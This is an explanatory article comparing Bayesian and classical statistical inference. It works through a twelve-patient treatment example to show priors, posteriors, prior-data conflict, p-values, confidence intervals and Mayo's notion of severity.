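# Bayesian and classical inference: how prior belief and data are combined, and where the two traditions disagree

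## What do Bayesian and classical statisticians disagree about?

Statistical inference draws conclusions about something nobody can observe directly, such as how well a drug works in patients at large, from a limited set of observations. The two dominant traditions are Bayesian inference and classical inference, which is often called frequentist. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantity (the prior) and uses the data to revise it into a new distribution (the posterior). Classical inference assigns no probability to the unknown quantity and judges a procedure by how often it errs over repeated samples. Sprenger (2013) writes in *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference* that Bayesians care about how credible a hypothesis is given the evidence, while frequentists care about how reliable the procedure behind a conclusion is.

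The disagreement also came up in physics after researchers at CERN announced in July 2012 that they had found the Higgs boson. They had reasoned, in the classical way, that if no such particle existed, results this extreme would turn up by chance about once in two million times. Tony O'Hagan, a Bayesian statistician, objected in an email to fellow Bayesians that requiring such strong evidence made sense only if the particle was extremely improbable beforehand or a false announcement would be a disaster, and that neither seemed true. According to Sprenger, the exchange soon turned into a general dispute about the two schools.

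### Twelve patients

A much smaller study is enough to show where the two traditions disagree. Twelve patients each try an old and a new treatment for the same complaint, and nine do better on the new one. This suggests that the new treatment is better, but with so few patients, it could also happen by chance even if the two treatments were equally good.

A statistician needs a statistical model, which is a family of probability distributions over the study's possible results, with one distribution for each way the world might be. Here those ways differ only in the chance that a patient does better on the new treatment. This chance is the parameter, which statisticians usually write θ (theta). If θ is 0.5, there is no difference between the treatments; if it is above 0.5, the new one is better. The sample is what the study recorded, nine patients better and three worse. The sample space is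 the set of all the records the study could have produced. For twelve patients, it contains 2¹², or 4,096, sequences of "better" and "worse".

The model also includes the assumptions that every patient has the same chance θ, that one patient's result doesn't affect another's, and (for now) that the doctors settled on twelve patients before they began. The first could reasonably be challenged, since real patients differ from one another. But Bayesians and classical statisticians can make the same assumptions and still disagree, and this section is about that further disagreement.

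Take any one sequence with nine "betters" and three "worses". Its probability is θ multiplied by itself nine times, times (1 − θ) multiplied by itself three times. There are 220 such sequences, because there are 220 ways to pick which nine of the twelve patients do better. So

P(9 of 12 | θ) = 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

where the upright bar means "if the parameter has this value". For k successes in n trials, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) has the same expression with θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ and, in place of 220, the number of ways to pick k things out of n.

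For a fixed θ, this formula gives the probability of each possible number of successes. If we instead fix the result at nine successes and let θ vary, the formula becomes the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the parameter. The likelihood is about 0.054 at θ = 0.5 and about 0.258 at θ = 0.75, so nine successes in twelve are nearly five times as probable if the chance of success is 0.75 as if it is 0.5.

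The likelihood gives the probability of the data under each value of θ. It isn't a probability distribution over θ, because the area under its curve is 1/13 rather than 1. So it does not follow that 0.75 is five times as probable as 0.5. To work out how probable it is that θ is 0.75, one needs a prior distribution for θ, and one also has to accept that it makes sense to assign probabilities to values of θ.

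### What "probability" means

A doctor looking at the twelve patients would presumably want to know the probability that the new treatment is better, but whether such a probability exists depends on what "probability" means.

On one interpretation, a probability is a long-run frequency, such as the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses. In the nineteenth century, John Venn identified probability with the proportion in an actual series; Richard von Mises later preferred the value that the proportion would settle towards if the series never ended. Both definitions apply only to things that happen repeatedly, such as patients doing better or worse. A strict frequentist therefore cannot give the doctor a probability that θ is above 0.5, because that hypothesis is either true or false and does not vary from one occasion to the next.

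This problem has a partial solution. Suppose the new treatment was one of a hundred candidates, and somebody knew how many of them really worked. Then the share of working treatments among those that do this well in a trial would be a valid frequency. But it depends on a figure from outside the trial that usually nobody has.

The frequency reading also has awkward consequences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes. A person belongs to many groups at once, such as men, non-smokers and philosophy professors, and the share who live to eighty differs from group to group. It is unclear which share is that person's probability of living to eighty. Von Mises held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person, a conclusion most people would want to avoid.

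On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this idea in the 1920s and 1930s and tied it to betting. Suppose a bet pays a dollar if the new treatment is better, and somebody would be equally happy to buy or sell it for 80 cents. That person's probability that the treatment is better is then 0.8. Bets measure belief imperfectly, because people can refuse them or bluff, but the definition covers hypotheses and one-off events. There are also arguments that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. One is that anyone whose betting prices break those rules can be led to accept bets that together lose money whatever happens.

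So only the second reading allows "the probability that the new treatment is better". The drawback is that this probability is a particular person's degree of belief. Ronald Fisher, who did more than anyone to build the classical alternative, dismissed such beliefs as "mere psychological tendencies" of no use to science. That is too harsh. Some Bayesians, called objective Bayesians, hold that the evidence largely settles what a reasonable person should believe, so belief need not be arbitrary. Bayesians can also still talk about frequencies. In the twelve-patient trial, θ is itself a chance, a fact about how patients respond, and the Bayesian has degrees of belief about what that chance is.

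### Data fixed or parameter fixed

A table can show the difference. It has one row for each value of θ (a fine grid of values is enough) and thirteen columns, for zero to twelve patients doing better. Each cell contains the probability of that column's result if θ has that row's value. Each row adds up to 1, and both schools accept every number in the table.

A classical statistician works along one row of the table. The row for θ = 0.5, for example, shows how often each result would come up if the treatments were equally good, and the statistician considers the nine that occurred along with the ten, eleven and twelve that could have occurred but didn't. A Bayesian works down the column for nine, the observed result, and compares the rows, because the uncertainty is about which value of θ is true. To turn that column into probabilities for θ, the Bayesian must first give each row a weight,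 which is what the prior does. Bayes' theorem then combines the weights with the likelihood. The lecture notes *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference* draw the same contrast between holding the parameter constant while studying repeated measurement and holding the measurement constant while letting the parameter vary according to the prior.

The table shows the source of each side's main complaint about the other. Bayesians ask why the classical conclusion should depend on columns for results that never occurred. Classical statisticians ask where the row weights behind the Bayesian conclusion came from, since the trial did not supply them. The argument has lasted in large part because neither complaint rests on a misunderstanding.

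Bayarri and Berger (2003), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, recall that Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of the classical theory, repeatedly pointed out that the repetitions he had in mind were different real problems. A statistician uses one method on a blood-pressure drug this month and a vaccine the next, and wants it to be right as often as advertised over a whole career. Textbooks tend to describe somebody repeating the same experiment forever with the same fixed θ, which is unfair to the classical side because nobody does that. They fix θ for mathematical convenience, since a method that is right 95% of the time whatever the value of θ will also be right 95% of the time over any mixture of problems. Bayarri and Berger think Bayesian methods should also have to be right as often as advertised across real problems, because something would be badly wrong if a Bayesian's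 90% statements came true only about 70% of the time.

### A short history

The Bayesian approach is much the older of the two. In December 1763 Richard Price read to the Royal Society in London an essay by Thomas Bayes, an English minister who had died two years before. Its problem was the one the twelve patients pose: from the number of times that an event has happened and failed to happen, find the chance that its probability lies between two limits. Pierre-Simon Laplace, apparently unaware of Bayes, gave a much fuller treatment in 1774, and "inverse probability", as later writers called the method, remained the usual way to draw inferences into the early twentieth century. It had critics, who disliked the habit of treating all values of the parameter as equally probable beforehand, but, as Fienberg (2006) explains in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*, nobody had a systematic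 alternative that people could use. Fisher provided one. His paper of 1922 introduced likelihood as a thing distinct from probability and made "parameter" a standard word, and his book of 1925 gave researchers formal tests of significance. Neyman and Egon Pearson found those tests short on mathematics and worked out a theory of testing with known error rates, to which Fisher responded with years of caustic attacks. Some amalgam of the two soon displaced inverse probability anyway. (The label "classical" is thus rather odd, and Fienberg says so: if anything deserves it, the methods descended from Laplace do.)

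Harold Jeffreys in Cambridge and de Finetti in Italy kept the Bayesian approach going in the 1930s but won few converts. The revival dates from the 1950s, when Leonard Savage, who had read de Finetti, published a book that derived personal probability from axioms about rational choice, and Dennis Lindley, who had attended Jeffreys's lectures, gradually came to the same view. The earliest printed use of the adjective "Bayesian" that historians have found is by Fisher, who used it disparagingly in 1950. Classical thinking still dominated most American statistics departments for decades, partly because Bayesian calculations were difficult. A posterior usually involves an integral that has no exact solution, and Bayes himself could only put bounds on his when the counts were large. *Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022) traces the solution to a method that physicists published in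 1953, in which a computer moves at random among the possible values and, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its probability. Keith Hastings generalised it in 1970. In 1990 Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed statisticians how many problems a related technique could handle, and by then computers were fast enough to run it.

### A difference of goals?

Bayesians and frequentists use the same models and likelihoods. Larry Wasserman, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2012 blog post that the schools differ in their goals rather than their methods, so using Bayes' theorem does not by itself make someone a Bayesian. On his account, Bayesians aim to analyse degrees of belief, with no guarantee about how often their conclusions will be right. Frequentists aim to build procedures that do have such a guarantee, and don't claim that these represent anyone's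 beliefs. A frequentist may therefore freely use a prior to construct a procedure, as long as the procedure is ultimately judged by its error rates. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald derived what he called Bayes solutions and then judged them in this way, by how they performed over all possible samples.

The definition fits the example of the twelve patients fairly well. A doctor deciding what to think of this one treatment has the first goal, while an agency that will rule on hundreds of treatments and wants to limit how many useless ones it approves has the second. Both can be right even if they report different numbers from the same nine successes.

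It fits the statisticians themselves less well. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Comments on Wasserman's "what is Bayesian/frequentist inference?"* (2012), welcomed the point that using conditional probability doesn't make anyone a Bayesian, but thought long-run guarantees were too narrow an account of what frequentists want. Fisher would have agreed with her, because he thought Neyman and Pearson's error rates suited quality control in a factory, whereas a scientist wants to know what the data at hand show about a particular hypothesis. Lindley denied that Bayesian methods were the old ones plus a prior. In a passage that *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"* (2012) reproduces, he called the full Bayesian approach a "drastic change" in how one thinks about statistics.

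Andrew Gelman of Columbia University, perhaps the best-known Bayesian now writing, describes Bayesian methods in *bayesian inference is not what you think it is* (2025) as a "souped-up" version of standard ways of fitting a model to data. He doesn't see his work as putting probabilities on scientific hypotheses. In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026), he follows the statistician Donald Rubin in treating Bayesian statistics as a way to produce inferences and frequentist statistics as a way to evaluate them. One can then do both, and Gelman thinks that anyone who wants to compare methods has to do frequentist evaluation.

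That is a sensible way to work, and it probably describes much of current practice better than Wasserman's definition does. Bayarri and Berger judged in 2003 that the dispute over methods had become much quieter, though the philosophical one had not. But the two roles can still conflict. A reader commenting on Gelman's 2026 post argued that Bayesians restrict how an inference is made, while frequentists restrict what it must achieve, and that in some hard cases no Bayesian method achieves what the frequentist wants. A statistician in that position has to give up one of the two requirements.

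## How are a prior and a sample combined?

Bayes' theorem combines the prior weights on the values of θ with the likelihood of what happened to the twelve patients. For a parameter θ and data y, the theorem is

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

Here p(θ) is the prior, p(y | θ) is the likelihood, and p(θ | y) is the posterior. The remaining term, p(y), is the probability of the data averaged over all values of θ, weighted by the prior. It is the same for every θ, so dividing by it only rescales the result so that the posterior adds up to 1.

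Bayes' theorem follows from uncontroversial algebra. The probability that θ has a certain value and the data are y equals p(θ) × p(y | θ), and it also equals p(y) × p(θ | y). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(y) gives the theorem. A value of θ with prior probability zero therefore still has probability zero afterwards, whatever the data, which matters when choosing a prior.

### Nine successes in twelve

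For a success rate θ, the most convenient priors are beta distributions. The curve of a Beta(a, b) distribution is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). When a = b = 1, the curve is flat and the prior is uniform. When a and b are equal and greater than 1, the curve is a hump centred on 0.5 that narrows as they grow.

Suppose s patients do better and f do worse. The likelihood is proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ, so prior times likelihood is

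θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ × θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ = θᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ᶠ⁻¹

This is the curve of a Beta(a + s, b + f) distribution, so updating the prior only requires adding the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family, as it does here. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) derive this result and similar ones for other kinds of data in *The Bayesian Way*.

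Under the uniform prior, nine successes and three failures give a Beta(10, 4) posterior. Its mean is 10/14, or 0.714. A 95% credible interval, which leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end, runs from 0.46 to 0.91. The probability that θ is below 0.5 is 0.046, so the doctor can be told that the new treatment is better with a probability of about 95%, a number that a strict frequentist would not supply.

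But that number depends on a prior that few doctors would hold. Under a uniform prior, a success rate near 0.95 is as probable as one near 0.55, but most new treatments are not dramatically better than old ones. A sceptical doctor might instead start from Beta(10, 10), which has 95% of its probability between 0.29 and 0.71. The posterior is then Beta(19, 13), with a mean of 0.594 and a 95% credible interval from 0.42 to 0.75. The probability that θ is below 0.5 rises to 0.141. With the same data from twelve patients, the odds that the new treatment is better are about 21 to 1 under the uniform prior and 6 to 1 under the sceptical one.

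### What a prior is worth in patients

The posterior mean, (a + s)/(a + b + n) for n patients, can be rewritten as

[(a + b)/(a + b + n)] × prior mean + [n/(a + b + n)] × sample proportion

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample proportion. The sample's weight is proportional to n and the prior's to a + b, which is called the prior's effective sample size. The sceptic's prior has an effective sample size of 20, as though the sceptic had already watched 20 patients, 10 of whom did better on the new treatment. The prior mean of 0.5 gets a weight of 20/32 and the sample's 0.75 gets 12/32, so the posterior mean is 0.594. The uniform prior counts as two patients, one of whom did better on the new treatment, which is why its posterior mean is 0.714 rather than 0.75.

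A strong prior can amount to claiming data that do not exist, as Greenland (2010) points out in *Comment*, an epidemiologist's reply to a paper on the merging of the two traditions. A good way to question a prior is therefore to ask what evidence supports it. A sceptic with a Beta(500, 500) prior, for example, should be able to justify giving it the same weight as data from a thousand patients.

A prior built from real earlier patients is usually worth fewer patients than went into it. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of the antibody secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease. The investigators gave 24 patients the drug and only 6 a placebo, because they could also draw on the placebo groups of eight earlier trials, which had 513 patients in all. Response rates in those groups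 ranged from 12% to 37%. Because the rate clearly differed between trials, the prior built from the 513 patients was worth only about 36. Enlarging the eight old trials would not have helped much, since most of the uncertainty was about how the new trial's rate would differ from theirs.

### Measurements instead of counts

The same averaging works for measurements such as blood pressure. If individual results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with known variance σ² and unknown mean θ, and the prior for θ is normal with variance τ², then the posterior is also normal. Its mean is an average of the prior mean and the sample mean, weighted by their precisions. Precision is one over the variance, so it is 1/τ² for the prior and n/σ² for the sample mean of n patients. The posterior's precision is the sum of the two.

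For example, suppose the prior for a drug's average effect has a mean of a 4-point fall and a standard deviation of 2, and the average fall in a trial of 100 patients is 10 points. If individual results have a standard deviation of 10, the trial's average has a standard deviation of 1. The precisions are 0.25 for the prior and 1 for the trial, so the posterior mean is (0.25 × 4 + 1 × 10)/1.25, or 8.8 points, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.89. The prior's effective sample size is σ²/τ², or 100/4, so it has the weight of 25 patients, compared with the trial's 100.

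### More data, and predictions

A posterior can serve as the prior for the next batch of data. If four of the first six patients had done better and then five of the next six, the uniform prior would have become Beta(5, 3) and then Beta(10, 4). A single update with all twelve patients gives the same result. The order of the batches makes no difference, provided that θ is the same throughout.

To predict whether the next patient will do better, a Bayesian averages θ over the posterior. This gives the posterior mean, which is 0.714 under the uniform prior. The uncertainty about θ starts to matter when predicting two future patients. The chance that both do better is (10 × 11)/(14 × 15), or 0.524, slightly more than 0.714 squared, which is 0.510. It is higher because if the first patient does better, θ is more likely to be high, so the second is more likely to do better too.

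Most realistic models have no such formulas, so a computer draws thousands of values from the posterior instead. The share of draws below 0.5 then estimates the probability that θ is below 0.5. In the method from 1953, the computer proposes a small random move from the current value of θ. It always accepts the move if prior times likelihood is higher at the new value, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old. The hard-to-calculate term p(y) cancels out of that ratio, so the computer doesn't need it. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, warns that such an algorithm may miss part of the posterior, and says that complex models may need testing on simulated data first.

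### When the prior and the data conflict

Averaging the prior and the data is sensible when they roughly agree, but it can give a strange answer when they don't. *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials* (Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, 2009) adapts a textbook example in which experience with similar compounds suggests that a drug will help about 20% of patients and at most 40%. A Beta(3, 12) prior expresses this fairly well. After 16 of 20 patients respond, the posterior is Beta(19, 16), with a mean of 0.543 and a 95% credible interval from 0.38 to 0.70. This interval excludes both the rate of 0.2 expected from the earlier compounds and the rate of 0.8 observed in the patients.

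Prior-data conflict occurs when the prior made data like those observed very improbable. One can check for it using p(y), the probability that the prior and the model together gave to each possible result before the trial. Under the Beta(3, 12) prior, the probability of 16 or more responders in 20 was about 0.0002. Under the sceptic's Beta(10, 10) prior, a split at least as uneven as nine to three, in either direction, had a probability of 0.25. The sceptic's prior and the results from the twelve patients therefore differ only a little, and a compromise between them is reasonable. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) links such a check to fragile conclusions, arguing that the prior has a large influence relative to the data when the observed result lies far out in the tails of what the prior predicted.

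Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, explains that in the normal case the posterior settles in the middle because of the shape of the curves. A normal curve falls extremely fast away from its centre. If a prior centred on 0 and a likelihood centred on 10 both have a standard deviation of 1, then at 10 the likelihood is at its peak, but the prior is down by a factor of e⁵⁰. At 5, each is down by a factor of only e¹²·⁵, or e²⁵ together. The posterior density is therefore about 70 billion times as high at 5 as at either centre, even though neither the prior nor the sample supports 5 on its own.

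Worse, the posterior doesn't reveal this problem. In the blood-pressure example, a prior centred on a rise of 20 points would have given a posterior mean fall of 4 points, with the same standard deviation of 0.89 as before. Someone who saw only the posterior would think the effect was well established.

### Priors that give way

One remedy, which de Finetti proposed in the 1960s, is a prior with heavier tails. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the normal, but its tails fall off far more slowly. If a Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 replaces the normal one above, the prior density at 10 is only 101 times lower than at its peak, and the value 10 becomes about 70,000 times as probable as 5. The posterior then stays close to the data. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi similarly use a Cauchy prior on the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), for their drug, and the posterior moves much closer to the patients'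 results. When the prior and the data do not conflict, the prior still contributes to the posterior.

How much of a conflict a heavy-tailed prior removes depends on the shape of its tails. Gagnon shows that a badly placed Student-t prior, the usual heavy-tailed choice, still slightly affects the posterior's spread. The Student-t also fails when the prior is badly overconfident, with a tiny scale around a wrong value. Gagnon proposes a curve whose tails stop falling, which deals with both cases. These results are for regression. O'Hagan and Pericchi reviewed the wider theory in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* and concluded that it did not yet cover models as complex as those in routine use.

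A mixture prior is easier to explain to a doctor. It combines an informative prior with a vague one, and the weight on the vague part is the probability that the earlier information isn't relevant, as in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019). Once the data are in, Bayes' theorem updates the weights by multiplying the odds between the two parts by the ratio of the probabilities of the observed result under each.

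Suppose the prior for the drug is an equal mixture of Beta(3, 12), based on the earlier compounds, and a uniform distribution. The probability of 16 responders in 20 is 0.00015 under Beta(3, 12) and 1/21, or about 0.048, under the uniform distribution. Observing 16 responders therefore reduces the weight on the earlier compounds from 50% to 0.3%, and the posterior mean is 0.772, close to the observed response rate of 0.8. If only 4 of 20 had responded, the two probabilities would have been 0.140 and 0.048, and the weight would have risen to 75%. Even someone who was initially 90% sure that the earlier compounds were relevant would be only 2.8% sure after 16 responders.

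Making the vague part of the prior too vague can stop it from correcting a wrong informative part. A prior that spreads its probability over an enormous range gives almost none to any particular result, so the informative part keeps nearly all the weight however wrong it is. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a hypothetical trial with 150 treated patients, 50 controls and historical data equivalent to 100 more controls. With a practically unlimited vague part, the weight on the historical data stayed at 1 however badly they conflicted with the new controls. When the true control response was half a standard deviation above the historical one, the analysis declared a useless treatment effective nearly every time, because the historical data made the control group look worse than it was.

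As a precaution, analysts usually make the vague component of the prior only as informative as data from a single patient. Ratta and colleagues find that when the prior and the data conflict extremely, even this little information pulls the estimate far enough to cause false positives. They recommend choosing the component's weight and spread together, in which case a very wide component can work well.

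Heavy tails and mixtures also make it harder to measure how much information a prior carries. For one Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom, Neuenschwander and colleagues get an effective sample size of 33, 67 or 133, depending on the method. They favour the method that gives 67 because only that one meets the requirement that, after N more patients, the expected effective sample size of the posterior should be the prior's plus N. Other measures are calculated after the data have been collected, to show how much the prior actually contributed. Arena, Waldorp and Marsman (2026) report in *What is your Prior Worth?* that these measures can be negative when the prior and the data conflict.

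A referee of the paper by Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi reasonably objected that a researcher who had built a prior carefully would want it to influence the posterior, or would at least want someone to investigate its conflict with the data. Fúquene and colleagues reply that nobody knows their own beliefs well enough to tell a normal tail from a Student-t tail, so one may as well choose the tail that behaves better. That is a fair reply about the tails, but it doesn't answer the referee's point about investigating the conflict. Using a prior that automatically loses influence when it conflicts with the data means assuming that the data are sound, as Gagnon openly does, but a surprising result can also come from faulty randomisation or a recording error. Greenland takes a conflict between prior and likelihood as a sign that the researcher understands the situation less well than they thought,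 which is a reason to investigate.

### Trying several priors

It makes sense to repeat an analysis with other priors that a reasonable person might hold. This is called a sensitivity analysis, and the FDA says that sponsors should plan one in advance. The table gives one for the nine successes in twelve, adding a milder sceptical prior and an optimistic one.

| Prior | Worth in patients | Posterior | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that θ is below 0.5 |
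|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | Beta(10, 4) | 0.714 | 0.46 to 0.91 | 0.046 |
| Mildly sceptical, Beta(5, 5) | 10 | Beta(14, 8) | 0.636 | 0.43 to 0.82 | 0.095 |
| Sceptical, Beta(10, 10) | 20 | Beta(19, 13) | 0.594 | 0.42 to 0.75 | 0.141 |
| Optimistic, Beta(15, 5) | 20 | Beta(24, 8) | 0.750 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.002 |

All four posteriors favour the new treatment, but how strongly they favour it depends on the prior. A doctor who wanted to be 95% sure before switching would switch under the uniform and optimistic priors and wait under the other two. The uniform prior only just meets this standard. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure turns it into Beta(2, 2), and the posterior probability that θ is below 0.5 rises to 0.059.

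## How does classical inference reach a conclusion without a prior?

Changing the prior for the twelve patients changes the Bayesian conclusion. A classical statistician uses no prior and takes every probability from the sampling distribution, which gives the probability of each possible result for a given value of θ. This distribution is one row of the table described earlier. If the treatments are equally good, all 4,096 sequences of "better" and "worse" are equally probable. Nine patients do better in 220 of them, ten in 66, eleven in 12 and all twelve in one.

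These probabilities are about possible studies, most of which will never take place. In *Theory of statistical estimation*, Fisher (1925) described the source of such frequencies as an infinite hypothetical population and admitted that the idea needed a more exact definition. For the twelve patients, this population would be an endless series of twelve-patient studies like this one.

### The p-value

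A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the tested hypothesis is true. Here the tested hypothesis, usually called the null hypothesis, is that θ = 0.5. The doctors fixed the number of patients in advance, so the results at least as extreme as nine are nine, ten, eleven and twelve. The p-value is (220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4096 = 299/4096, or 0.073. A different stopping rule could give a different p-value.

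It isn't obvious that "extreme" should mean a high number of successes. Any single sequence has a probability of 1/4096 under the null hypothesis, so the improbability of the observed sequence can't by itself count against the hypothesis. Sprenger similarly points out that ten heads in a row is as improbable as any particular sequence of five heads and five tails, and looks suspicious only because we have a biased coin in mind as the alternative.

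Under Neyman and Pearson's rule, the best way to test one value of θ against another is to rank the possible results by how much more probable they are under the alternative. For k successes in twelve, the likelihood at θ = 0.75 divided by the likelihood at θ = 0.5 is 3ᵏ/4096, so each extra success triples the ratio. The order of the results is the same for any other alternative above 0.5, so counting only results at the high end is right if the question is whether the new treatment is better. If the treatment might also be worse, three or fewer successes are as extreme as nine or more, and the two-sided p-value is 0.146.

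### Evidence or a rule for deciding

Fisher read a small p-value as evidence against the null hypothesis, because either the hypothesis is false or something very improbable has happened. On this reading, a p-value of 0.073 is rather weak evidence that the treatments differ. A large p-value would show only that the study had failed to show a difference, not that the treatments are equal.

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, wrote that no test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true. They thought a test could instead provide a rule of behaviour that would not lead people wrong too often. The Type I error rate is how often a test rejects a true hypothesis. Failing to reject a false hypothesis is a Type II error. The power of a test is the probability that it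 avoids a Type II error, and it depends on how far the hypothesis is from the truth.

Suppose the doctors want a Type I error rate of at most 5%. If they rejected the null hypothesis at nine or more successes, they would do so 7.3% of the time when it was true. Requiring at least ten lowers that rate to 79/4096, or 1.9%, so they can't reject the null hypothesis with nine successes. But if θ is 0.75, meaning the treatment is better for three patients in four, the power of this test is only 39%, and they would fail to reject the null hypothesis 61% of the time. With 23 patients and rejection at 16 or more successes, the Type I error rate would be 4.7% and the power 80%.

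Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, complained that textbooks neglected this calculation, so researchers ran important experiments with little chance of finding what they were looking for. He wrote that an experiment with a Type I error rate of 1% and a power of 2% is not worth performing.

Neyman and Pearson left the investigator to judge which error is worse, since the mathematics can't determine it. They compared the choice to deciding how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner, which depends on the punishment and on the danger of releasing criminals. Neyman later used the example of a food additive that might cause cancer. The manufacturer most wants to avoid condemning a harmless additive, so it tests the hypothesis that the additive is safe. A consumer would instead test the hypothesis that it is dangerous, because the worse error for them is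 eating a carcinogen. The same experiment on mice could fail to reject either hypothesis.

Fisher thought this approach was wrong for science. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935), he wanted a theory of inductive reasoning that did without the assumptions of inverse probability, and a rule for behaviour did not provide one. He argued elsewhere that nobody can quantify the consequences of a mistaken conclusion in pure research, so weighing those consequences cannot decide what the evidence shows. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), he blamed the reinterpretation of significance tests as "acceptance" procedures on several misapprehensions. The example of the twelve patients supports his objection, since nine successes and six successes lead to the same decision under the 5% rule, although nine favours the new treatment more. Researchers now commonly report a p-value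 along with a fixed threshold and a power calculation. Sprenger calls this combination strictly incoherent, because the p-value is meant to measure evidence and the threshold to limit errors.

### Intervals made from tests

A test can use any value of θ, not only 0.5. Neyman's method for constructing a confidence interval is to test every value and keep those that are not rejected. For a 95% interval from nine successes, one discards a value of θ if it gives nine or more successes a probability below 2.5%, or nine or fewer a probability below 2.5%. The first condition removes everything below 0.428 and the second everything above 0.945, which leaves the Clopper-Pearson interval, from 0.43 to 0.95.

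The method works because the interval misses the true value of θ only when the test of that value rejects it. That happens in at most 5% of samples, whatever the true value is, so nobody needs to say beforehand which values are plausible. The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval containing θ, not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

Other intervals replace the exact probabilities with the normal curve. The simplest, the Wald interval, is the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error here is √(0.75 × 0.25/12), or 0.125, so the interval runs from 0.505 to 0.995. This excludes 0.5, although the exact two-sided p-value for 0.5 is 0.146. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each value of θ under test instead of from the observed proportion. The table compares the intervals and gives their coverage (the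 share of repeated samples in which an interval captures the true value) for twelve patients when θ is 0.9.

| Method | 95% interval for 9 in 12 | Coverage if θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.43 to 0.95 | 99.6% |
| Wilson | 0.47 to 0.91 | 97.4% |
| Wald | 0.505 to 0.995 | 71.3% |

The Wald interval does badly mainly because, when θ is 0.9, all twelve patients do better 28% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single number 1. The Clopper-Pearson interval is wider than it needs to be. The Wilson interval is a reasonable compromise. Its midpoint is 0.689 rather than 0.75, about what you would get by adding two successes and two failures to the data. A Bayesian would attribute this shift to a mild prior centred on 0.5, but the classical justification for the interval is its coverage.

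### Severity

Deborah Mayo thinks error rates can be evidence about the case at hand. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, give the example of a student who scores very high on a hard exam. This student would almost certainly have scored lower without knowing the material, which is a better reason to trust the score than the fact that people who trust such scores are rarely wrong.

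They call this severity. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with it less if the claim were false. If θ were only 0.5, the probability that eight or fewer patients did better would be 0.927, so the claim that θ is above 0.5 passes with a severity of 0.927. The severity is 0.775 for the claim that θ is above 0.6 and 0.507 for the claim that it is above 0.7. Nine successes are therefore fairly good evidence of some improvement but poor evidence of a large one.

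The same calculation shows why a failure to reject in the 5% test doesn't justify concluding that the new treatment can't be much better, say that θ is at most 0.75. If θ were 0.75, ten or more successes would have occurred only 39% of the time, so the study had little chance of exposing the claim if it was false.

Power is calculated before the data are in, so it is the same whether a result narrowly misses significance or falls well short of it. Mayo and Spanos give the example of a test of whether an average is above 12, with 100 measurements and a standard deviation of 2, where a sample average above 12.4 counts as significant. The power against an average of 12.2 is 0.169 whatever the result, but the severity of the claim that the average is at most 12.2 is 0.171 if the sample average is 12.39 and 0.977 if it is 11.8. Severity also corrects for very large samples, which can make a tiny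 difference significant. If the result only just reaches significance, at 1.96 standard errors above 12, the claim that the average is above 12.1 has a severity of 0.956 with 25 measurements but only 0.484 with 1,600.

Severity is an improvement on "reject" and "do not reject". But Sprenger, who leans towards the Bayesian side, objects that it is mathematically close to a one-sided p-value and shares its problems. For the claim that θ is above 0.5, severity is exactly one minus the p-value, or 1 − 0.073 = 0.927. Neither number reflects how plausible the claim was to begin with. Sprenger illustrates this problem, which he raises against significance tests in general, with a blood donor who tests positive for HIV. The test is right 99% of the time whether or not someone is infected, so an uninfected donor would very probably have tested negative. Yet if only one person in 10,000 is infected,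 the probability that this donor is infected is about 1%.

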